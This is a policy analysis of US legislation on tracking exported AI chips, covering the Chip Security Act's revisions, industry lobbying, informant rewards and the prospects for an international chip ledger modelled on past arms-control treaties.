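Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025 with Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat. Senator Tom Cotton sponsored a Senate companion bill, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group.

Under the original version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act*, the Commerce Department would have had 180 days to require location verification on every advanced chip before export. Export-licence holders would have had to tell BIS promptly if they had credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or showed signs of tampering. Commerce would also have studied ways to "modify the functionality" of smuggled chips, which helps explain why critics thought the bill left room for a kill switch.

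The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, about a week after prosecutors announced the Super Micro charges. Reports conflict on what the revised version requires. Asianet Newsable cited a release from the House's select committee on China, which said the bill would make the Commerce Department implement location verification. ZDNet Korea, citing Bloomberg, reported that the bill would not force companies to install location tracking or remote disabling.

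The bill's wording supports ZDNet Korea's account. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the March version, which requires a "chip security mechanism" and treats location checks as one option among several. In June, Huizenga offered a similar text for the House defence bill. It would let Commerce accept regular inspections at the buyer's site, a written assurance from a US-headquartered company that it still controls all its chips, timed replies to a landmark server, or any other method that gives "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

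The China committee (the House Select Committee on the CCP) may have been describing the original bill. Its March summary closely follows a list in its earlier *Smuggling Case Shows Urgent Need for Bipartisan Chip Security Act*. By contrast, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) describes the requirement only as "chip security mechanisms", although it quotes the China committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, on location verification.

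Supporters also overstate what the bill does about kill switches. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the bill "explicitly forbids" them. Huizenga's text does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, or a location check that needs physical changes to a chip, but it does not ban them either, and Commerce would keep its other powers under export law.

### What companies would have to do

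Lawmakers weakened most of the bill's requirements between May 2025 and June 2026.

| | May 2025 bill | Huizenga's June 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on exported chips | Location verification within 180 days | A method of Commerce's choice within one year |
| Reports of suspected diversion | Required from licence holders within 180 days | Commerce may require them within one year |
| Study of stronger measures | Within one year | Within two years |
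| Stronger measures, if Commerce thinks them appropriate | Required within two years of the study | Optional, within two years of the study |
| Record of each chip's location and user | Optional | Optional |
| Waiver | None | Commerce may waive any requirement |

The March text that Rehman quotes required Commerce's final rule to include a duty to tell BIS whenever a check failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted. By June, the wording was that the rule "may include" such a duty. If that wording becomes law, Congress will have required the checks but not the reporting of failed ones. Huizenga's text also doesn't specify who would report, and requires Commerce to consult the public on that question. Companies would have a reasonable time to repair a faulty check before reporting.

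If President Trump signed the defence bill at the end of December 2026, Commerce would owe Congress a report by late July 2027, proposed rules by late September and final rules by the end of 2027. The stronger measures might not arrive until the end of 2030. Rehman, who favours the bill, thinks these deadlines are far too long. She also objects that inspections would be "periodic" rather than random, which would give an owner time to prepare. Rehman says she has no legal experience, but the bill's text supports both complaints. Commerce could still make surprise visits and act well before the deadlines.

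The commerce secretary could waive a requirement only after consulting the State, Defense and Energy departments and concluding that the checks unduly burdened American competitiveness and conflicted with national security. The secretary would also have to find that existing export powers hadn't dealt with competition from foreign chips that escaped the checks. Congress would get 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis, but the text gives it no veto.

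### What is missing from a ledger

The bill would let Commerce build part of a ledger but wouldn't require it to. Nobody would have to report a sale unless Commerce asked for the information, and the optional record wouldn't have to include earlier owners' names. The record would also leave out chips in the United States and those that Huawei makes and sells in China. A chip already abroad would come under the rules only when it went to another country or to a new user in the same country.

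However, Commerce's power to collect information grew. Under the 2025 bill, it could demand details for the record only from licence holders. Huizenga's text extends this to anyone involved in designing, making, selling, distributing or guarding an exported chip. This is close to the duty on foreign resellers for which Convergence Analysis had found no precedent. A Malaysian reseller might still ignore the request, but Commerce would have a clearer legal basis for punishing it.

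Rehman wants the record to be compulsory, partly because it could later help verify a treaty. However, the exempt chips would leave large gaps in the record.

### Export licences and rented chips

The Commerce Department has also considered a much broader system. Bloomberg's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported in March that officials had drafted a rule requiring American permission for virtually all AI chip exports, regardless of destination. It said officials might substantially change the draft or shelve it.

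Commerce doesn't seem to have issued the rule. On 16 November it introduced licences for chips bound for five named countries, which would have been unnecessary if exports to every country already needed one.

Worldwide licensing would have given BIS a record of almost every first export. But a licence shows what a company may ship, which can differ a lot from what it ships. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted its H200 shipments to China. A register compiled from those licences alone would have wrongly listed hundreds of thousands of chips as being in China.

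The November rule also covers Chinese developers' rentals of restricted chips abroad. Eastland describes it as a first step towards keeping Chinese firms off clusters that could train advanced models. Cloud companies need to know who their customers are to follow such a rule, so the rule should create some of the rental records that a sales ledger would lack.

Congress may go further. The AI Overwatch Act, also due to go into the defence bill, would restrict remote access by Chinese AI firms and block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China. Eastland reports that the sales ban would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues described an earlier version as permanent.

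### Could BIS keep the records?

The Chip Security Act would bring BIS very few extra staff. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the March version would create work for ten full-time employees. They would cost an average of $240,000 each a year, or $12 million in total up to 2031. That is $2 million to $3 million in most years, or between 1 and 2 per cent of BIS's 2025 budget.

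Those ten people would write the regulations, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports for Congress. The estimate doesn't mention running a registry. Fist and Grunewald put the cost of a full registry with random inspections at about $11 million a year, nearly as much as the budget office expects the whole Act to cost over its first five years.

Following up discrepancies would take much of the effort. Suppose ten million chips were abroad and 1 per cent of them led to a query each year, for reasons such as an unsigned delivery or an unrecorded repair. BIS would have 100,000 queries to answer. Ten employees working 220 days a year would each have to settle about 45 a day, even if they did nothing else. Software could close most of the simple ones, but staff would still have to investigate the rest, for example by telephoning a warehouse in Johor.

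BIS might not even get the ten employees, because the defence bill authorises programmes and Congress decides separately whether to fund them. Convergence Analysis similarly pointed out that the president could order BIS to create a register but generally couldn't give it more money without Congress.

### The industry's objections

The cost to companies is less certain than the cost to BIS. The budget office expects the bill's private-sector mandate to cost less than $214 million a year, because companies should already have the information that Commerce would request. But that estimate covers only companies that don't need an export licence. The office treats anything a company must do to obtain or keep a licence as a condition of the licence, so the estimate leaves out much of what Nvidia might spend.

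The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster recalled Nvidia's representatives telling him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster is a sponsor of the bill, the representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. His account became easier to believe on 30 November, when Nvidia announced that foreign neoclouds would have to install its location-reporting software.

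Trade associations had also asked for proof that location checks work "at a global deployment scale" before any law required them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, because nobody can show that a system works worldwide without deploying it worldwide. A trial in one country would be a sensible compromise, which Huizenga's text would allow because Commerce could set different requirements for different regions.

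Another complaint was that many data centres are cut off from outside networks and so couldn't answer a location check. The Action Fund replies that operators of these centres could use inspections or written assurances instead. That answers the objection, but the most isolated sites would then depend on the methods that need the most staff or the most trust.

The Information Technology Industry Council argued that tracking could make American chipmakers less competitive. The Action Fund claims the reverse. It argues that without tracking, Washington must either block sales to countries where smuggling is likely or let the smuggling continue, whereas verified chips could go to more countries. Huizenga's text calls for any recommendations from Commerce on relaxing export rules for chips with security mechanisms, but it doesn't require Commerce to relax them. A chipmaker would therefore have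 to pay for the checks before knowing whether they would open new markets.

### How lobbying stopped the GAIN AI Act

In October 2025, the Senate passed a defence bill containing the GAIN AI Act, which would require chipmakers seeking export licences to certify that American customers had priority, according to Mondaq. The provision had bipartisan support, but Senate approval doesn't guarantee that it will be in the final bill.

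The House and Senate then had to agree on a single bill. Eastland notes that the White House and government departments typically lobby for final changes at this stage. Nvidia led a campaign against the GAIN AI Act with White House backing, and the negotiators dropped it. Senator Jim Banks, the act's Republican sponsor and an opponent of Nvidia's campaign, says the company spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) also reports that Nvidia opposed the provision and that the final law left it out.

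The White House remained an obstacle in January 2026, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for a bill requiring licences for advanced chip exports. Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, publicly opposed the bill. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Mast, replied that Sacks could advise the president to sell H200s to China, but that he himself advised the opposite.

### What changed in November 2026

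Support for the Chip Security Act was growing before Nvidia's troubles that autumn. On 15 July, *Tech* (2026), from the office of Senator Jim Banks, carried a report that the act would go into the Senate's defence bill along with the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act, which restricts sales of chipmaking equipment. A week later the House passed its own defence bill by only 216 votes to 212, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. But the defence bills still had to go through the kind of negotiations that had ended the GAIN AI Act.

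Two events in November made the three bills harder to remove. Democrats won control of both chambers in the midterm elections. Then Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Beijing called the spying allegation unfounded. Huang resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump pressed its directors to do so. Lau and colleagues report that his return added to the pressure for stricter controls.

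The Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported putting chip restrictions in the final bill. Jeffries was due to become Speaker in January, when the new Democratic majority took office. Opponents who removed the bills in December could therefore expect to face them again in a Congress less favorable to their side.

The White House also became more cooperative. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* reports that the White House had supplied the AI Overwatch Act's provisions on remote access, although it had not endorsed the three bills. Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last holdout. He first signalled his support on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), shortly before his committee questioned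 Huang.

Huang told the senators that the most advanced chips should go to American companies. Banks asked why Nvidia had fought the GAIN AI Act, which Huang had called "detrimental" to the United States. Huang said he didn't recall the remark and didn't know the details of the bill.

Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, and Trump had to sign it. Congress has passed one every year for half a century, so the Chip Security Act was very likely to become law, though the June wording might change.

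### Paying people to report smuggling

Another bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would pay informants 10 to 30 per cent of the fines collected if their original information led to a successful case, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The Senate passed the bill in May 2026 and sent it to the House.

BIS would have 120 days to set up a secure website for tips. It would have to open a formal investigation within 60 days of a credible report and update the informant every 30 days. Employers couldn't dismiss or harass staff for lawfully reporting a violation. The scheme resembles one at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, which has paid informants more than $2 billion since 2011.

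Rewards for informants could be large, because US export law allows civil fines of up to twice the value of an illegal sale. For a $55.6 million order like Hao Global's, the maximum fine would be about $111 million, and the informant's share would be $11 million to $33 million. Fines would pay for the rewards, and honest buyers wouldn't have to disclose anything or change their chips.

Informants can also reveal things that a ledger can't. Any of the people who allegedly swapped serial-number stickers in the Super Micro case could have told BIS that the machines were dummies.

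But the rewards depend on BIS collecting the money. A warehouse worker who exposed a shell company with an empty bank account would get nothing. American protections against dismissal might be of little use to someone working in Malaysia or Thailand, where many of the alleged diversions took place. BIS would also need investigators to meet the 60-day deadline for every tip, including those from people who were mistaken or wanted to hurt a competitor.

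A ledger would make tips easier to check, since BIS could look up any serial numbers an informant sent in, as it could have done with the Shanghai rack. The reward scheme would be much weaker under a treaty, because an engineer who revealed a government's secret data centre would risk prison for espionage, and there would probably be no fine to fund a reward.

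## Would other countries join?

The United States can order its own companies to report chip sales and threaten foreign companies that refuse. But a global ledger would need other governments to pass reporting laws, admit inspectors and trust whoever kept the register. None of them seems to have said publicly whether it would join, so the best guide available is how several have responded to related American rules.

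### What each country has at stake

An export ledger would put little burden on the United States, because foreigners would do most of the reporting. But under a treaty with the same rules for everyone, the United States would have the most to declare, because American companies own more AI chips than companies from any other country. President Trump doesn't want to share the American lead in AI with China, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. A full list of American chips would let China measure that lead.

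Taiwan's chipmaker TSMC already counts the wafers it makes for each customer, so it could report them cheaply. The obstacle is diplomatic, because China claims Taiwan and opposes letting it join treaties as a state. Taiwan could still take part through an arrangement like the one it has with the IAEA. It isn't a member of the agency, but IAEA inspectors have checked its nuclear material for decades under an agreement that includes the United States.

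Two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, make most of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. Their sales records could expose a chipmaker that reported too few chips. An H200 has six stacks of this memory, so 10,000 of them need 60,000 stacks. If a chipmaker reported 10,000 H200s but had received 72,000 stacks, auditors would ask whether the other 12,000 were spares, waste or parts for 2,000 unreported chips. But both companies have large factories in China, which gives South Korea a reason not to join a ledger that Beijing opposes.

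Japan and the Netherlands supply machines that chip factories need. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would give allies 150 days to adopt American restrictions on chipmaking equipment or face American enforcement. Dutch ministers have publicly criticised it. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the bill goes "far, far too far" and that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China*, 2026). The Dutch company ASML earned 33 per cent of its €32.7 billion revenue from China in 2025 (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026).

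Sjoerdsma objected to limits on sales, not to a record of them. The Netherlands introduced its own controls on some of these machines in 2023 and prefers to judge each sale separately. It might accept a ledger that left those decisions to the Dutch government, but probably not one that Congress imposed.

If China joined, it would get a count of American chips and could check whether the United States was keeping to an agreed limit. In return, it would have to reveal how many chips its own factories can make, and perhaps which of its companies hold smuggled ones. The threat of losing American chips may no longer persuade China to join. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a "paucity of orders" from China for the H200, the best Nvidia chip it is allowed to buy, while Chinese companies tried to develop their own. He also thought those companies were "probably many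 years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

Malaysia has more reason to cooperate. Data centres made up 35.2 per cent of the investment it approved between January and September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, is planning GPU disclosures that would cover only chips under American export controls. Those disclosures would help BIS, but a treaty register would also need to list any Huawei chips.

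Johari takes a practical view of American conditions: "Whoever is willing to comply, comply, then you can buy the chip." But he also wants Washington to tell Malaysia which companies intend to bring in GPUs, as Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* reports. A shared register would give him that information, unlike a database that only BIS could read.

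Countries with few chips have little to declare and little to gain from joining, unless membership helps them buy or rent computing power. But if they stayed out, a developer might hide a data centre in one of them. The IAEA excuses countries with very little nuclear material from most of its reporting. A chip treaty could do the same for countries with few chips, but the exemption would have to end before a large data centre opened there. Saudi Arabia, for example, kept its nuclear exemption until the end of 2024, when it had nearly finished building a research reactor.

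### Export control under another name

Under the November licensing rule, a supplier needs an American licence to sell chips to a Malaysian company's data centre in Johor, while an American company with a data centre next door may be exempt, even though both must obey Malaysian law. Exporters must also find out whether anyone in China owns or controls the foreign data centre's customers. If the data centre won't say, the rule presumes the exporter knows that the data centre is serving Chinese companies on a scale that requires a licence, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

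A ledger run by BIS would make the relationship even less equal. American officials could look up every chip the Malaysian company owned, but Malaysian officials couldn't look up chips in Texas. The US government would write the rules, judge the evidence and choose the penalty. The company has no vote in American elections and would have to fight any penalty under American law. Its government couldn't easily protect it either. The Vanguard USA reports that the Commerce Department may respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and blacklistings.

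The ledger would also give the US government intelligence about other countries' computing capacity, which it could use in trade disputes unrelated to smuggling.

Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, made a similar argument about the MATCH Act, saying Washington was "effectively seeking to dictate how sovereign nations regulate business activities", according to Global Times' *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in dividing the United States from its allies. But the Dutch foreign ministry also insists that export control is a national decision, and Sjoerdsma complained that Washington lets some advanced AI chips go to China while demanding tighter controls from others.

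The objection correctly describes a BIS ledger, which would be export control. CNAS and Cheng proposed their American registers for that purpose. The US government can reply that countries often attach conditions to sensitive exports and that nobody has a right to buy Nvidia's chips. That is a fair defence of an American register, but it doesn't give other countries a reason to treat the register as theirs.

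### Would buyers go elsewhere?

CSIS compares tracked chips to the F-35, an American fighter jet. It says Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered or backed away from buying the jet, partly because they worried about American control through its software. It warns that chip customers could similarly turn to chipmakers in France, Germany, the Netherlands or Israel that seem more neutral.

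The comparison supports only part of the argument. CSIS also lists rising costs among the reasons, and Switzerland's dispute was largely about price. Denmark ordered 16 more F-35s in October 2025, despite Trump's threats to take over Greenland. Fighter buyers also have European alternatives, whereas no European company sells a close substitute for Nvidia's best chips. A new designer would probably need TSMC to make its chips, and the November rule requires foundries to get an American licence to supply certain advanced chips to designers without approved or authorised status. Holland & Knight note that Israeli designers can't qualify for the authorised category.

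Chinese suppliers are harder for Washington to reach. Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council predicts in DQIndia that Chinese companies would market their products as "tracking-free". He would rather Congress gave BIS more money and staff. The council's members sell American AI hardware, models and cloud services, so they would bear much of the cost of tracking. That interest doesn't make his prediction wrong, but his examples are of governments replacing or banning American software, and none involves a buyer of AI chips.

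There is little actual evidence of switching. Chinese companies have bought fewer American chips, but their government discouraged some purchases and Washington blocked others, so the decline doesn't show what customers would do if they were free to choose. In May 2025, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project using 3,000 Huawei AI chips, but her office withdrew the remarks a day later. The announcement shows some interest in Chinese chips, but it came before Nvidia or Congress required any tracking. No buyer outside China seems to have publicly rejected an American AI chip because of tracking.

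It is too early to conclude that none will. Nvidia announced compulsory monitoring for foreign neoclouds only on 30 November 2026, and companies usually order chips months ahead. The next round of orders would be better evidence, especially if Huawei had enough chips to offer foreign customers a real choice. For now, most buyers probably want the chips more than they dislike the tracking.

### Equal rules or leverage?

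Supporters of a treaty ledger can answer much of the sovereignty objection by proposing that American and Chinese companies declare their chips under the same rules as Malaysian ones, and that several governments run the ledger together. Sealed entries would stop those governments from reading everything in it. Judging by TradeLens, shared software alone probably wouldn't be enough, so members would also need an equal say over the rules and the inspectors.

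Members should also get something for joining. For example, registered data centres could be allowed to buy chips without an individual export licence. If a licence took three months and each chip could be rented out for $2 an hour, a data centre waiting for 1,000 chips would lose about $4.3 million in rent, so it would probably accept a lot of paperwork to avoid the delay. But the United States would give up its power to refuse a sale in advance, and would want the register to be reliable first.

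Vitalik Buterin argues that if people must limit AI, they should do the hard work of negotiating equal limits for everyone rather than let one party dominate the rest. The weekly signatures he proposes follow the same principle, because they would keep either every machine running or none.

Al Ramiah and colleagues rely more on leverage, looking for chokepoints in the supply chain where governments can control who gets computing power. They want an international body, perhaps modelled on the IAEA, and open designs for security hardware so that all sides can check it. But new export controls could also be grounds for refusing to renew a chip's licence, so a company that bought a chip lawfully could lose the use of it if another government changed its policy.

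Leverage can work before every country agrees, but it also gives the countries under pressure a reason to escape it. CSIS says Beijing has used American controls to justify large investments in Chinese chip designers such as Biren and Moore Threads. Rules that bind every country equally create less resentment, but they require the United States to accept limits it has the power to avoid.

The two approaches can work together if governments use access to chips to persuade others to join, then apply the same rules to every member. The Chemical Weapons Convention did something like this by restricting trade in listed chemicals with countries that stayed out. The American chemical industry supported ratification partly because it didn't want to lose sales.

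### What earlier agreements required

Al Ramiah and colleagues draw on three agreements about dangerous technology: the nuclear non-proliferation regime, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 countries coordinate their export controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses.

| | Nuclear non-proliferation | Chemical weapons | Wassenaar |
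|---|---|---|---|
| Who declares | Members without nuclear weapons declare all their nuclear material; the five recognised nuclear powers choose what to offer | Every member, including what its private factories make above set amounts | Members tell one another about some sales and refusals |
| Who inspects | The IAEA | The convention's own organisation | Nobody |
| How long agreement took | About three years from the first American and Soviet drafts in 1965; in force in 1970 | About 12 years of talks, ending in 1992; in force in 1997 | About two years; in operation in 1996 |
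| What happens to outsiders | The main suppliers refuse most nuclear exports unless inspectors cover all of a country's nuclear activities | Members may not sell them the more dangerous listed chemicals | Each member decides for itself whether to sell |

The Wassenaar Arrangement was quick to set up because it requires little of its members. They decide by consensus, so Russia, which is a member, can block changes to the control lists. China is not a member. Countries might sign up to a chip ledger modeled on Wassenaar, but without inspectors it couldn't reveal the kind of false entry that prosecutors describe in the Super Micro case.

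The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has inspections, but it lets only five countries keep nuclear weapons, which India has long called unfair. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three acquired nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its export restrictions in 2008, when the United States wanted closer relations with India, so even the penalty for staying out depended on politics. A chip treaty that limited everyone except the United States and China would invite the same complaint of unfairness.

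The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 members, is the best model for equal treatment. But it took the longest to negotiate, and governments had largely stopped seeing chemical weapons as useful. They see AI chips very differently. If a chip treaty took 12 years from 2027, countries would sign it in 2039, long after most of the chips now in use had been scrapped.

### Could the producers start alone?

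The United States and Taiwan could register most new AI chips made outside China, because American companies design most of them and TSMC makes them. South Korea could add a check on memory chips. Japan and the Netherlands would add less to the count, but they could help stop new factories from operating outside the ledger.

Nuclear exporters formed a similar club after India tested a nuclear device in 1974. Seven of them began meeting in London the following year and agreed on common conditions for sales. The Soviet Union was one of the seven, so a buyer could not easily use one superpower's offer to get looser conditions from the other. China joined in 2004.

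A chip club without China would look more like CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted sales to communist countries during the Cold War. CoCom lasted more than 40 years, but companies in member countries sometimes broke its rules. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway secretly sold the Soviet Union equipment for shaping quieter submarine propellers.

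A producers' club could do most of what export enforcement requires, but it would leave out far too much computing power for a treaty. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that China had around 2 million H100-equivalents in total at the end of 2025, or 9 per cent of the world's stock. A ledger that covered the other 91 per cent would still miss enough computing power for 40 clusters like Larch's. The club could trace some of China's chips to their first buyers, since Nvidia sold many of them legally, but it would have no records of Huawei's.

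More Chinese production would widen this gap and give foreign buyers another supplier if the club cut them off. The club could try to slow that production by withholding machines and repairs. IO+ reports that without ASML's maintenance, Chinese factories would produce fewer usable chips within 12 to 18 months. But the Dutch government rejects the MATCH Act's ban on repairs, among other measures, and fears the bill would speed up China's efforts to replace foreign machines. China's two big memory makers have already stockpiled enough ASML equipment for three years of expansion.

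Starting with the chip-producing countries still makes sense for export control, and it would give officials practice at running a register. If those countries hoped to turn the arrangement into a treaty later, they would need to offer China membership on equal terms from the beginning. Otherwise, Beijing would have good reason to see the group as a new CoCom, the Cold War body that coordinated Western limits on exports to communist countries.

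### Has the US–China dialogue discussed counting chips?

The United States and China began talking about AI in 2026, but no public account of the dialogue mentions counting chips. On 20 September, Bessent proposed a channel for the two governments to tell each other about serious AI incidents, not a treaty. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

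Five days later, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI. The two governments agreed to exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again in November and set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that before the November meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent also listed how to test advanced models and how to keep human judgment in control as topics.

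Bessent said afterwards that Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. Both governments promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. That same week, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures over Washington's new chip restrictions. The two sides may have discussed chip counts in private, but they were in a poor position to do so.

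Experts who spoke to VOA expected the dialogue to produce a system for reporting incidents, not comprehensive rules for AI. One of them, Paul Triolo, said each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. A joint chip count would need similar preparation, because neither government seems to have a complete register of the chips in its own country.
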